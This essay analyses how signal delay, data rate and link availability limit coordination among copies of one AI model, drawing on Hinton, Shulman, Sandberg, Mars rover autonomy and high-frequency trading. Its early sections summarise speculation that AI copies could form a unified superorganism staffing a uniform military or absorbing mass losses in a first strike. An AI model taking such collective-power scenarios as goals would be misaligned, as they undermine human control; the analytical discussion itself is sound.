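# Delay, data rate and jamming as limits on coordination among copies of an AI system

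## The claim that AI copies can act as one

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can load the same weights onto many machines and run them side by side. Each running session is an instance, or copy, of the model. Several writers on the future of AI expect such copies to cooperate far more closely than the people in a firm, a government or an army do, so closely that it makes more sense to call them one agent than many.

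Most of these writers have in mind copies in data centres connected by fast, reliable cables. Copies might also run on ships, aircraft, submarines and spacecraft, or near a front line. Their links may then have long delays or low data rates, an enemy may jam them, and a single transmission may reveal the sender's position. How much of their advantage the copies keep under those conditions depends on which parts of it rely on communication.

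### The case for treating copies as one agent

The best-known version of the argument is about learning. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, points out that thousands of identical digital agents can each study a different dataset and then pool what they have learned by averaging their weight changes. Suppose $N$ copies start from the same weights $w$, and copy $i$ works out a change $\Delta_i$ from data that only it has seen. Every copy then moves to

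$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{N}\left(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_N\right).$$

After this step the copies are identical again, and their weights reflect all $N$ datasets, although each copy was trained on only one. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. People cannot do the same because no two brains are wired the same way, so a teacher has to talk and the student has to imitate, which is slow.

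In a podcast passage that CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* reproduces, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections share on the order of a trillion bits. Human speech runs at about 39 bits per second in any language, according to the forum post *Mindmeld*, so a three-second sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits, about one ten-billionth as much. A person would need some 800 years to speak a trillion bits. This comparison uses raw bits and probably overstates the gap, since a trillion adjusted weights need not amount to a trillion bits of new knowledge. Hinton's summary for a 2025 lecture, on the page for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, makes a looser and more modest claim, that copies are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

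Even at the lower figure the advantage is huge, but it is an advantage in training, and most models in use today have frozen weights. Averaging gives each copy extensive knowledge before deployment, but no information about what another copy is currently observing.

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, started from motives instead. He considers emulations, hypothetical software models of particular human brains, that can be copied freely. An owner could save one emulation's state and put copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations to get a clear picture of its loyalties. Every later copy of that state would start with the same loyalties. Because experience would ordinarily make the copies diverge, the members of what Shulman calls a superorganism consent to be deleted after a short stint of work and replaced by a fresh copy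 of the saved state. He expects such a group to solve collective action problems without a higher legal authority, and suggests that its copies could staff "an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force". They would also accept losses that people would not. In one of his examples, a first strike destroys the enemy, but retaliation kills 90% of the aggressor's population. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary individuals, but a superorganism could replace the missing members as soon as it had the hardware.

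Very little of this needs a good communications link. A ship can carry a saved state, and Shulman's scheme for joint treaty inspections allows the copies to send only short, public messages, so that nobody can hide a code in them. The drawback of resets is that a fresh copy has the loyalties of the saved state but none of what its predecessor learned on the spot. For longer jobs, Shulman proposes taking a new snapshot once the copy has learned what the job requires, but this also preserves some of the drift that resets are meant to remove.

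In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect that a collective of advanced AIs, in the extreme case copies of a single base agent, could have closely matched goals and communicate at very high data rates. A central planner could then gather information from every member and direct them all, whereas a human organisation needs layers of managers because each person can take in only a little information. One form they imagine is a super-collective of nearly uniform members that share knowledge continuously, even over large distances. They also list the speed of light and incomplete observation among the limits that no AI escapes. They leave open whether identical language models gain much from working as a group, since human groups owe part of their strength to diversity.

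*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay its author worked on with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, makes the boldest version of the claim. It imagines Google run by a central AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with copies of that AI replacing 30,000 middle managers. The central system sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what they learn. The copies exchange internal representations instead of words, so they almost never misunderstand each other, and the firm looks like "a unified intelligence" from outside. The author is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

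Users of AI safety forums often make a shorter version of the argument, that a million instances with identical weights amount to one agent because one update fits them all and each can understand what any other writes. Critics reply that copies tuned for different jobs no longer have identical weights, and that nobody can merge a million separate tunings without damage. Defenders answer that large training runs already work with updates combined from thousands of processors, even though some of the updates are out of date. One defender describes a fleet that sends its hard cases to a central cluster and downloads the improved model, with no copy more than hours behind. A lag of hours hardly matters for sharing skills, but it would be far too long for sharing the position of a moving vehicle.

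*Mindmeld* is more useful here than most such posts because it states a criterion. According to the post, whether a set of entities stays separate or fuses into a superorganism depends mainly on how fast the members can communicate and how faithfully they can copy themselves. Distance and jamming impair communication but not copy fidelity. By this criterion, copies that act as one agent in a data centre could become separate agents once they disperse.

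*The Pando Problem*, another forum essay, questions whether shared weights pick out a single individual. Pando is a grove of around 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah, all growing from one root system. If one trunk is cut down, the others remain standing, but it is hard to say whether a disconnected clone planted elsewhere would still belong to Pando. A commenter on the essay offers a more hopeful comparison for copies that have lost contact. In split-brain patients, whose two cerebral hemispheres have lost their main connection, the halves still largely cooperate, and the commenter suggests that each fills the gap with predictions about the other. The commenter was unsure how far the analogy goes, and it breaks down for copies several hundred kilometres apart, which do not share a body and surroundings as the two hemispheres do.

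### What an instance consists of

Instances of the same AI system share weights, but each has its own context, which is everything it has received or produced so far in its session, including instructions, sensor readings, messages and its own earlier reasoning. A language model reads and writes this material in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes sets of numbers called keys and values and stores them in a KV cache so that it need not recompute them for every new token. The cache's contents depend on the weights as well as the text, so one instance can use another's cache unchanged only if both have the same weights. Sending such internal state instead of text is called latent communication. It is the basis for the promise that copies will never misunderstand each other, but it takes far more bits than sending the text.

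A policy is the rule that maps what an instance has observed to what it does. With $\theta$ for the weights and $c_i$ for the context of instance $i$, the instance draws its next action $a$ from a distribution

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid c_i).$$

All copies have the same $\theta$, and so the same $\pi_\theta$, but their $c_i$ differ. *Context as a Resource* (2026) describes current software for teams of AI agents as one frozen policy running over one or more contexts. Some designs put everything into one context. Others let a parent context spawn children, give a lead and several workers mailboxes for messages, or place a permanent router in front to hand out tasks. In the paper's description, the agents act on a shared workspace of files and databases, and much of their coordination happens through it. Copies on two ships with no link between them have no such workspace.

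Copies can also diverge before they receive different information from the outside world. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gave instances of a model the same case, let them begin with different reasoning, and inferred their beliefs from the probabilities they then stated. The instances differed only in this earlier reasoning. Evidence from one instance usually helped to predict another, which fits the idea that much of what a model believes comes from training. But evidence from the same instance was generally a better predictor, and sometimes a much better one.

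Philosophers and lawyers dispute what counts as an individual AI. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), which builds on work by the philosopher David Chalmers, distinguishes the model, the hardware that runs it, the model as it runs through one conversation on whatever hardware (a "virtual instance"), and a thread of such instances that hand one conversation on to each other. The virtual instance is the useful unit for coordination, because what a copy has learned about its surroundings is in the conversation, not the hardware. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether seventeen instances of Claude, Anthropic's model, are one agent or seventeen, and notes that whoever makes a copy can copy the weights alone, the weights with the standing instructions, or the entire conversation so far. What two copies have in common therefore depends on what was copied, even when their weights are identical.

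### Shared policy, shared plan, shared information

Suppose ten copies of one model each steer a supply boat towards an island. Before they leave, they agree to land at the north harbour unless the sea there is too rough, in which case they will land at the south harbour. Halfway across, the links between them fail. The first boat to arrive finds the north harbour mined and turns away.

The ten copies still have the same policy and aims, and each still has the shared plan in its context. Any of the others would also have turned away if it had seen the mines, and none has a private reason to let the rest run into danger. But the copies no longer share current information, so nine boats keep following the plan towards the mines, using the same judgement that all ten share.

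When a link breaks, the copies therefore keep their shared policy and shared plan but can no longer share new information. The plan is less secure than the policy because nobody can now revise it for the whole group, and a copy that revises it alone, as the fourth boat just did, ends the agreement without the others noticing. The shared policy lasts as long as the weights stay the same and differences in context do not make the copies' behaviour diverge too much.

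*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) notes that being eaten by a tiger might not be so bad for an intelligent system if it can transfer its data to another instance. This benefit depends on the link, because a copy that is eaten before it transmits loses its data, just as a human scout would. The paper traces much of human intelligence to limited communication, and remarks that accounts of language assume that speakers cannot see into each other's minds. Similarly, copies without a link cannot see into each other's contexts.

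Human units also go into action with a common plan, and training and discipline give them roughly common aims. Identical weights therefore make a difference of degree, mostly in the policy. A naval captain has to guess how a colleague would judge a situation, whereas a copy can predict how other copies would judge it by working out its own judgment. That prediction will often be right, provided the copy has guessed correctly what the others are facing.

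### Latency, data rate and availability

Latency is the time a message takes to arrive. It cannot be less than the distance between sender and receiver divided by the speed of light, which is about 300,000 kilometres per second. Data rate is the number of bits per second that a link delivers. Availability is the share of time that the copies can use the link.

A link can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A van full of hard drives has a very high data rate but a latency of hours. A satellite in geostationary orbit, nearly 36,000 kilometres up, adds about a quarter of a second to every message it relays, whatever its data rate. A warship keeping radio silence has an availability of zero, even if its transmitters are excellent.

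For long messages the data rate adds to the wait. If the first bit takes $L$ seconds to arrive and the link delivers $R$ bits per second, a message of $S$ bits is complete after roughly

$$T = L + \frac{S}{R}.$$

*Mindmeld* gives ten terabits per second for the best optical fibre. At that rate, Hinton's trillion bits would take a tenth of a second to transfer, plus the latency. Over a radio link of one megabit per second, they would take more than eleven days, while a sentence of a hundred bits would still go through in a ten-thousandth of a second. As the data rate falls, sharing weights therefore becomes impractical long before sending orders and short reports does. High latency, by contrast, lets everything through, but the information is out of date by the time it arrives.

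### Friction and fog

Armies have always had to work with poor communications, and much of the vocabulary for the problem goes back to the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, whose *On War* was published in 1832, after his death. He used "friction" to mean the many small failures that make a simple plan hard to carry out, such as a column getting lost, an officer misreading an order or rain delaying the guns. He traced part of it to the fact that even a single battalion consists of many individuals, any of whom can cause a delay. The "fog of war", a phrase later writers took from his remarks on uncertainty, refers to how little a commander can reliably know when reports are late, contradictory or false. Identical weights could plausibly reduce friction, since copies may misread each other less and have no rival ambitions, but they would not prevent delays from physical causes such as weather.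 Nor do they reduce the fog, because someone still has to observe events and get the information to the others.

Copies with perfect links may coordinate so well that, when the links fail, they lose more coordination than any human unit would and still coordinate better than it does. Or they may end up coordinating about as well as human units, because they too would be acting on old reports and partial views. The open questions are what copies lose when they cannot communicate, and whether they lose less than human units do.

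## Signal delay and the size of a group that can act together

Better equipment can raise a link's data rate and keep the link open for longer, but it cannot reduce latency below the time light takes to cover the distance, which is 3.3 milliseconds for every 1,000 kilometres. Light in glass fibre travels at about two thirds of its vacuum speed, which raises the figure to 5 milliseconds. Cables also rarely follow a straight line between two places, and the equipment along the way adds further delay.

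In *Towards a Speed of Light Internet*, Singla, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2015) fetched 28,000 popular web pages from 186 locations and compared each delay with the time light would need for the round trip along the shortest path. The median ping, a minimal message and its echo, took 3.2 times as long as light. Indirect routes and the slower speed of light in fibre explain most of the gap, since together they slowed messages by a factor of 2 to 2.4. Fetching a page took 35 times as long as light, even without its pictures. This is partly because computers exchange several messages before the page arrives, to look up an address, open a connection and make the request.

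These measurements are more than ten years old, but the arithmetic behind the 35 still applies. A procedure that needs $k$ rounds of question and answer over a link with latency $L$ takes at least $2kL$. A long link therefore slows copies that consult each other at every step much more than it slows copies that send one complete report.

### Sandberg's test

Whether a delay matters depends on how much the parts of a system get done while they wait. Anders Sandberg measures this in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a post about hypothetical planet-sized computers, by comparing the latency $L$ with the time $t$ that one part needs for one processing step. When $L/t$ is near one, results from elsewhere arrive about when a part is ready to use them, and the parts can work in step. When the ratio is in the thousands, each part takes thousands of steps before it receives results from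 the others.

The test implies a maximum size. In a sphere of radius $R$, the longest path is the diameter, which a signal at light speed crosses in $2R/c$. If that may take no longer than one step, then

$$R < \frac{tc}{2}.$$

If a part has to send a request and wait for the reply, the signal crosses the sphere twice and the limit falls to $tc/4$. Both limits are for the worst case, where the two parts are on opposite sides of the sphere. Two points picked at random in the sphere are on average $36R/35$ apart, so a typical message takes about half as long as the slowest one.

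The ratio of signal delay to the time per step is near one for both brains and chips. Signals in a human brain take between a few milliseconds and 100 milliseconds, and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so Sandberg puts the ratio between 0.1 and 10. A microprocessor takes a step in about a nanosecond, and a signal crosses the chip in about a third of that. A system with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, roughly the size of the Earth, could stay synchronized only if each step took at least 0.04 seconds, which allows at most 25 steps a second.

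This rule of thumb leaves out how often the parts need each other's results. Copies that work on separate problems all day can tolerate a very high ratio. The answer also depends on what counts as a step, which can be defined in several ways for a language model.

### Delays on Earth and in space

The smallest candidate is one token. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives a speed of about 110 tokens per second, or 9 milliseconds per token, for Neon, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) reports 42 milliseconds per token for Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, and 11 milliseconds for a version with 8 billion.

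A decision takes much longer, because the model must write many tokens to reach it. Apertus-70B took 5.84 seconds on average to write a complete response, typically a few hundred tokens long. Neon took about 21 minutes on average per task in Artificial Analysis' test suite, but each of those tasks is closer to a long piece of work than to a single decision.

The table gives the shortest possible one-way delay for several links, assuming straight fibre for the first three and a vacuum for the rest. It also expresses each delay as a number of Neon's tokens, Apertus-70B's responses and Neon's tasks.

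| Link | One-way delay | Tokens (9 ms) | Responses (5.84 s) | Tasks (21 min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across a data centre, 200 m | 0.001 ms | 0.0001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Across a city, 40 km | 0.2 ms | 0.02 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Across an ocean, 6,000 km | 30 ms | 3 | 0.005 | under 0.001 |
| Up to geostationary orbit and down | 0.24 s | 26 | 0.04 | under 0.001 |
| Earth to Moon, 384,000 km | 1.3 s | 140 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
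| Earth to Mars, 225 million km (average) | 12.5 min | 83,000 | 130 | 0.6 |
| Earth to Mars, 362 million km (December 2025) | 20 min | 130,000 | 210 | 1 |

Neon generates three tokens in the time a signal takes to cross an ocean, or seven if the delay is 3.2 times the light delay, the ratio Singla and colleagues found for pings. Even a geostationary satellite link delays a signal by only about the time Neon takes to write a sentence. Sandberg's formula allows a radius of about 1,400 kilometres if the step is one token, and 880,000 kilometres, more than twice the distance to the Moon, if the step is one Apertus response. Copies that exchange finished answers could therefore stay synchronized from anywhere on Earth, as long as their links work.

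Distance matters even less for models that reason at length before answering, because a copy that asks another for advice spends nearly all of its wait on the other's reasoning. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI services, notes that these models' first visible words come tens of seconds after their first token. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took more than four minutes to produce its first token in one set of tests, and 45 minutes per task. In four minutes light travels 72 million kilometres, farther than the distance from Earth to Mars at its closest.

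Fast control tolerates less delay. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the motor controllers on NASA's Perseverance rover sample the motor current 64 times a second. If a copy across an ocean had to react to those readings, nearly four of them would pass during each round trip. Singla and colleagues cite similar limits for people. Delays above 50 milliseconds can spoil an online game or a joint musical performance, and convincing virtual reality needs delays below 20 milliseconds. A large language model could hardly run such a control loop even on the machine itself, since it would produce only one or two tokens per reading. A smaller program on the machine has to run the loop, however good the link to the other copies is.

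Delay on Earth also matters in financial trading, where firms compete over millionths of a second, and for undersea vehicles, which often have to signal by sound. Sound travels through water about 200,000 times slower than light travels through space.

### The effect of faster thinking

If better hardware made the copies think 1,000 times faster, the latency $L$ would stay the same while $t$ shrank to a thousandth, so $L/t$ would become 1,000 times larger. To a mind sped up by a factor $s$, a delay of $L$ seconds feels like $sL$ seconds would to us. The 30 milliseconds of an ocean crossing would seem like half a minute, the satellite hop like four minutes and a message to the Moon like 21 minutes. A message to Mars at its average distance would seem to take almost nine days.

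A Neon running at that speed would generate more than 3,000 tokens while a message crossed the ocean. The radius within which copies can stay synchronized at every token would shrink from 1,400 kilometres, the scale of a large country, to 1.4 kilometres, the scale of a university campus.

The number of copies within reach falls faster than the radius, because it depends on area. Singla and colleagues estimated how many people live within a 30-millisecond round trip of a capital city. The median capital had 7.5 million people within that range if signals travelled at 5% of light speed, and 49 times as many if signals were ten times faster. Thinking ten times faster has the same effect on $L/t$ as slowing signals tenfold, so copies spread across the Earth as people are would lose most of their close partners if they sped up that much. Owners of very fast copies would have a strong reason to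 put them in one building.

However, the outside world does not speed up when the copies do. A truck on a motorway moves less than a metre in the time a signal takes to cross an ocean. Delay therefore hinders fast copies most when they need each other's thoughts, for example while working on one proof or design together. When they only need to know where the trucks are, a message is as useful to them as it would be to slower copies, and they can do far more thinking about it in the same time.

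### What Mars rovers decide on board

Mars missions have worked with long delays for decades. A radio signal takes 25 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth and back at the average distance, and took 40 in December 2025. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), a release by the NASA laboratory that runs the rover, notes that the delay rules out steering by joystick. A bad route can strand a rover permanently, as happened when Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009.

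Engineers on Earth plan each day's activities and send the plan to the rover. For a drive, they use orbital images to choose waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and to mark areas the rover must avoid. Once the drive begins, the onboard software steers without help from Earth. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) describes how the software examines the ground up to 15 metres ahead, compares routes and steers the wheels around obstacles.

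Perseverance has covered about 90% of its distance autonomously, compared with about 6.2% for Curiosity, which landed in 2012, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). The 90% figure may overstate Perseverance's autonomy. Maimone and colleagues also give it, but in their breakdown by driving mode, the software was free to steer around obstacles for only 75% of the distance. For another 23%, the rover followed a path sent from Earth.

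Since October 2023 Perseverance has also adjusted its own timetable. Activities used to start at times set on Earth, but the On Board Planner now reschedules them according to actual conditions and how long each activity takes (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). It also decides when the rover sleeps and when its heaters run, within battery limits that the operators set. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) puts the gain in scientific productivity at more than 10%. This gain roughly measures the productivity lost by following a timetable written on Earth with old information.

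The light delay was often the smaller part of the wait. On a long drive, the Perseverance rover's estimate of its position can drift by up to 35 metres. If the estimate puts it too close to dangerous ground, the rover may stop early and wait for help. Specialists on Earth then match its panorama to orbital images and send back its location with the next instructions. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) says this can take a day or more, at least 36 times as long as the signals needed in December 2025. Most of that time is spent on human work and waiting for a contact. In February 2026 the rover began matching the images itself, in about two minutes and to within 25 centimetres.

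On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover made the first drives on another world planned by generative AI. JPL confirms that Anthropic's Claude planned the routes. It used orbital images and slope maps to identify rocks and sand ripples, and laid out a continuous path with waypoints. Engineers tested the commands on a virtual replica of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

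Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work. The engineers made only minor changes. They divided the route more finely in one narrow corridor because pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not received, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. The engineers expect the method to halve route-planning time.

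Claude did all of this on Earth. The drives show that a language model can do the planners' job, but no decisions moved to Mars, where the rover's main computers derive from hardware introduced in 1997. Delay was also not the reason for the one correction we know about. The pictures missing from Claude's context were already on Earth, and another copy with the same context would probably have planned the corridor the same way.

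The rover still needs engineers on Earth when conditions fall outside its rules. For two months in spring 2024 it could not use autonomous navigation, because the slopes exceeded the 16 degrees its settings allowed or the rocks were too dense. Later that year it crossed ground so featureless that its cameras could not track its motion, and drives failed on two days. For the third attempt, engineers switched off the usual safeguard and allowed up to 20 metres between successful checks, because they judged the ground firm enough. A copy of a capable model on board might have made that judgement itself, but someone would have had to authorise it to override a safeguard.

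### Groups within groups

Sandberg's answer to the size limit is to organise large systems as hierarchies. Small groups, whose members are close enough to keep in step, join into larger groups that exchange messages more slowly. He applies this to the old idea that a very fast civilisation would ignore the outside world because everything there would seem frozen. It might seem so to individual members, but the civilisation as a whole, coordinated by slow messages, could act slowly enough that the universe would seem to move at a convenient speed.

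A Mars mission already works like this. Each decision is made at a level that the necessary information can reach in time. The motor controllers react within hundredths of a second, the navigation software within seconds, and the engineers once a day. New driving software arrives even less often. Perseverance used one version from May 2024 until August 2025.

Copies of a model could share less detail the farther apart they are. Those in one building could share internal state at every token, those on different continents could exchange conclusions, and those on different planets could exchange plans. Each group would then have to act before hearing from the others. If a group on Mars and a group on Earth both have to approve a change of plan, the group that proposes it waits at least 25 minutes for an answer at the average distance. Until then, either group might do something that conflicts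 with the change. For copies that think 1,000 times faster than a person, that wait would be equivalent to 17 days for a person.

Slowing the whole system down does not fully solve the problem. Sandberg considers computers that produce much less heat when they run slowly, so they can be far larger. At 3% of full speed, the radius of a group that can act together grows about 30-fold, but the radius of the whole system can grow 1,000-fold. The system then contains about 30,000 times as many separate groups, so it is less unified.

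Signal delay limits the size of the super-collective that Genewein and colleagues imagine, whose members share knowledge continuously even over large distances. If its members ran at the speed of current models, light delay would allow it to span the Earth. At 1,000 times that speed, they could share every token only within a campus, and a central planner for the whole planet would have to leave most quick decisions to local groups.

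## High-frequency trading at the speed of light

Trading firms already leave their fastest decisions to local programs. A high-frequency trading firm uses computers to buy and sell shares and other securities faster than a person could react, and it rents space for its servers inside the exchanges' data centres. The firm's programs at different exchanges share an owner and a goal, so if they fail to coordinate, distance is more likely to be the cause than conflicting goals.

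In the United States, the most important distance is between Aurora, a town near Chicago where the main futures exchange has its computers, and northern New Jersey, where nearly all share trading takes place. Light takes 3.93 milliseconds to travel the 1,179 kilometres from Aurora to Nasdaq's data centre in Carteret. The New Jersey exchanges are 27 to 56 kilometres apart, which light covers in 90 to 186 microseconds (millionths of a second).

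A program at one exchange has only several microseconds to decide, according to *Operational criteria for quantum advantage in latency-constrained nonlocal games* (2026), which examines a proposal to link orders at two exchanges through quantum entanglement. If a decision takes four microseconds, Sandberg's ratio of delay to time per step is about 1,000 between Aurora and New Jersey. Apertus-70B, which takes nearly six seconds per response, would have the same ratio only if its messages took more than an hour and a half to arrive, longer than a radio signal takes to reach Saturn.

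### A stale quote in New Jersey

Latency arbitrage means profiting from public news by acting on it before others can adjust their prices. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, explain it with two securities that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They are the E-mini, a futures contract traded in Aurora, Illinois, and SPY, a fund whose shares trade in New Jersey. Their prices move almost together over a minute, but over ten milliseconds the correlation is only 0.09.

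Suppose a market maker, a firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell, is offering to sell 1,000 SPY shares in New Jersey at $112.00. The future then jumps by 2.5 index points, as it did one afternoon in August 2011, so each SPY share is now worth about 25 cents more. For at least 3.93 milliseconds nobody in New Jersey can know this, so the offer stays at the old price and is what traders call a stale quote.

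When the news arrives, the market maker's program sends a message to cancel the offer, while other firms' programs send orders to buy at $112.00. The exchange processes messages one at a time. If a buy order reaches it before the cancellation, the market maker sells shares worth $112.25 for $112.00 and loses $250.

Everyone in this race gets the same news at nearly the same moment and agrees on what it means. The market maker still usually loses, because it has to beat every rival. To cover these losses, it widens the gap between its buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors pay for them. The opportunities persist despite faster equipment. Budish and colleagues found that their median duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, while the profit per trade hardly changed.

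### Closing in on the light limit

Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013), in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, used trading data to work out how fast news of price changes travelled between the two markets. For every millisecond in which an E-mini trade changed the price, over 558 trading days between April 2010 and August 2012, they counted the SPY orders that traders added or withdrew at Nasdaq during the 30 milliseconds before and after. One such event proves little, but there are thousands a day, and the average count rises sharply when the news reaches New Jersey.

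In spring 2010 that rise came after seven to eight milliseconds. Later that year, a straighter fibre-optic cable, which cost about $300 million, cut the one-way delay to 6.65 milliseconds. Microwave links then cut it further, because signals travel faster through air than through glass and the links avoid most of the cable's detours. By August 2012 the first reactions came after three to four milliseconds.

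From public licence records, Laughlin and colleagues reconstructed 15 microwave networks on the route. The Earth's curvature limits each hop between towers to about 70 kilometres, so a signal passes through many radios on the way. The delay is

$$L = \frac{D}{c} + N L_{\text{radio}} + \frac{D_{\text{extra}}}{c},$$

where $D$ is the shortest distance, $N$ the number of hops, $L_{\text{radio}}$ the delay in each radio and $D_{\text{extra}}$ the length of the detours. At 10 microseconds per radio, the best network, with 20 hops and 9 kilometres of detours, was 0.23 milliseconds slower than light. The worst had 77 hops and 150 kilometres of detours, and lost 1.27 milliseconds. The fast networks were generally also the cheap ones, since they needed fewer towers. Laughlin and colleagues expected a well-planned network to reach 4.03 milliseconds, a tenth of a millisecond above the limit.

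The firms gave up data rate for this speed. All 15 networks together could carry about 3.4 gigabits per second, while fibre carries terabits. *Be grateful for drizzle* (MacKenzie, 2014), a report based on conversations with traders, describes how firms strip the market data down to what a microwave link can carry. They can do this because the essential information is only about one bit per second, as estimated by Laughlin and colleagues, who also estimated that the industry was spending more than $500 million to get it to New Jersey some three milliseconds sooner.

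From around the start of 2012, Laughlin and colleagues' data show some of the reaction in New Jersey coming less than 3.93 milliseconds after the trade in Aurora, too soon for any signal to have made the trip. They offer two explanations. Programs in New Jersey may have predicted the trade, for example from the balance of buy and sell orders in Aurora shortly before it. Or a firm may have scheduled orders in both places in advance and released them by GPS clock. The data fit both explanations, and the researchers could not check the exchanges' clocks directly. Either method would let programs act together without waiting for a message.

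For some time, there has been little delay left to cut on this route. A-Team Insight's *McKay Brothers Builds Out Low Latency Microwave Connectivity* gives the network operator's 2014 target for Aurora to Carteret as under 8.00 milliseconds, evidently for the round trip, which is within 0.07 milliseconds of the limit each way. Engineers can still improve the data rate at that speed. Hollow-core fibre guides light through air instead of glass, which saves more than 1.5 milliseconds per 1,000 kilometres, according to *Real Time Fully Loaded C band Low Latency Long Haul Transmission* (2025). In tests it carried 25.6 terabits per second over 1,439 kilometres, farther than from Aurora to New Jersey. According to Kendall's *Hollow-core fiber won’t hit cost parity for a decade* (2026), it costs $3,000 to $5,000 per kilometre of fibre, and its few buyers want it mainly for exchanges and for connecting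 AI data centres.

Oceans are harder to cross because microwave towers need a line of sight. Since 2023, a coalition of trading interests has been asking the US regulator for permission to send data by shortwave radio, which can travel far beyond the horizon. Amateur Radio Newsline's *Financial Traders Renew Plea for Use of HF Bands* reports that radio amateurs and the US Coast Guard object because they fear interference.

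### Races won by microseconds

Ordinary market data record only successful orders, so they don't show whether other traders attempted the same trade and failed. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained all the messages traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, including the failed ones. They counted a race when at least two participants went after the same stock at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

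For each stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, they found 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than the first loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races made up about 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them.

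The average race was worth only about £2, but scaling up to the world's stock markets gives a total of roughly $5 billion a year. The estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. Because it is based on nine weeks of trading in one country, it is more reliable as an order of magnitude than as an exact figure.

A newer study, *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026), uses more than a year of data from the Chicago futures exchange to examine what happens after news leaves the exchange. The exchange's computers often process successive transactions less than a microsecond apart, but they send at most one packet of data every 7.5 microseconds, so news of a burst of trading leaves in a queue. A program that handles each packet in less than 7.5 microseconds generally keeps up, and Maciejewski measured a working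 system that needed about one microsecond. A program that needs 32 microseconds falls behind, and one packet in a hundred then takes more than four times that long to get through. Delay is therefore worst when trading is busiest, even on a link of fixed length. The data leave out failed orders, so they cannot be used to update the London count of races.

### Where to put a coordinator

Two exchanges can have different best prices, without either being wrong, until news has travelled between them. Angel (2014), in *When Finance Meets Physics*, imagines two exchanges that both offer a share at $10. A seller at the first exchange then offers it at $9. Before word of this reaches the second exchange, a buyer there pays $10, the best price anyone at that exchange could have known about.

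American rules nevertheless require exchanges to respect a single national best price. Borrill (2026), in *Engineered Simultaneity*, argues that no such price exists, because it depends on where one collects the quotes. In June 2026 the US securities regulator proposed dropping the rule that makes that price binding. Prices collected in different places differ only briefly, though. In a study from 2015 and 2016 that Borrill cites, the official price matched the one from faster data feeds 97% of the time. Borrill correctly objects that the faster feeds also give only the view from one place, but a trader who relied on the slower official price would still rarely have noticed a difference.

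A firm that trades in Aurora and New Jersey at once can shorten its longest delay by running its program halfway between them. A program in Aurora receives New Jersey prices that are already 3.93 milliseconds old, and its order takes just as long to get back, so it trades in New Jersey on information that is 7.86 milliseconds old. A program at the midpoint would trade in both markets on information 3.93 milliseconds old.

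Wissner-Gross and Freer (2010), in *Relativistic statistical arbitrage*, proved that the best place to coordinate such trades can lie between the markets. They considered two securities whose prices drift apart briefly and then return to their usual relation. For sharp swings of similar size in opposite directions, the best distance $d$ from market 1 is

$$\frac{d}{D} = \frac{a_2}{a_1 + a_2},$$

where $D$ is the distance between the markets and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the speeds at which the two prices return to normal. If both recover equally fast, the best place is the midpoint. If market 1 recovers three times as fast as market 2, the coordinator should be a quarter of the way from market 1 to market 2. Wissner-Gross and Freer mapped these points for every pair of 52 major exchanges, using each exchange's turnover as a stand-in for recovery speed, and many of them fell in the ocean.

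They also note that the firm could do without the coordinator. The news from Aurora that prompted the coordinator's order could reach New Jersey by the time the order did. A program in New Jersey with the same rule could then work out the order itself and carry it out at the same moment, and a program in Aurora could do the same. Copies of one AI are well suited to this, as long as they all receive the same news.

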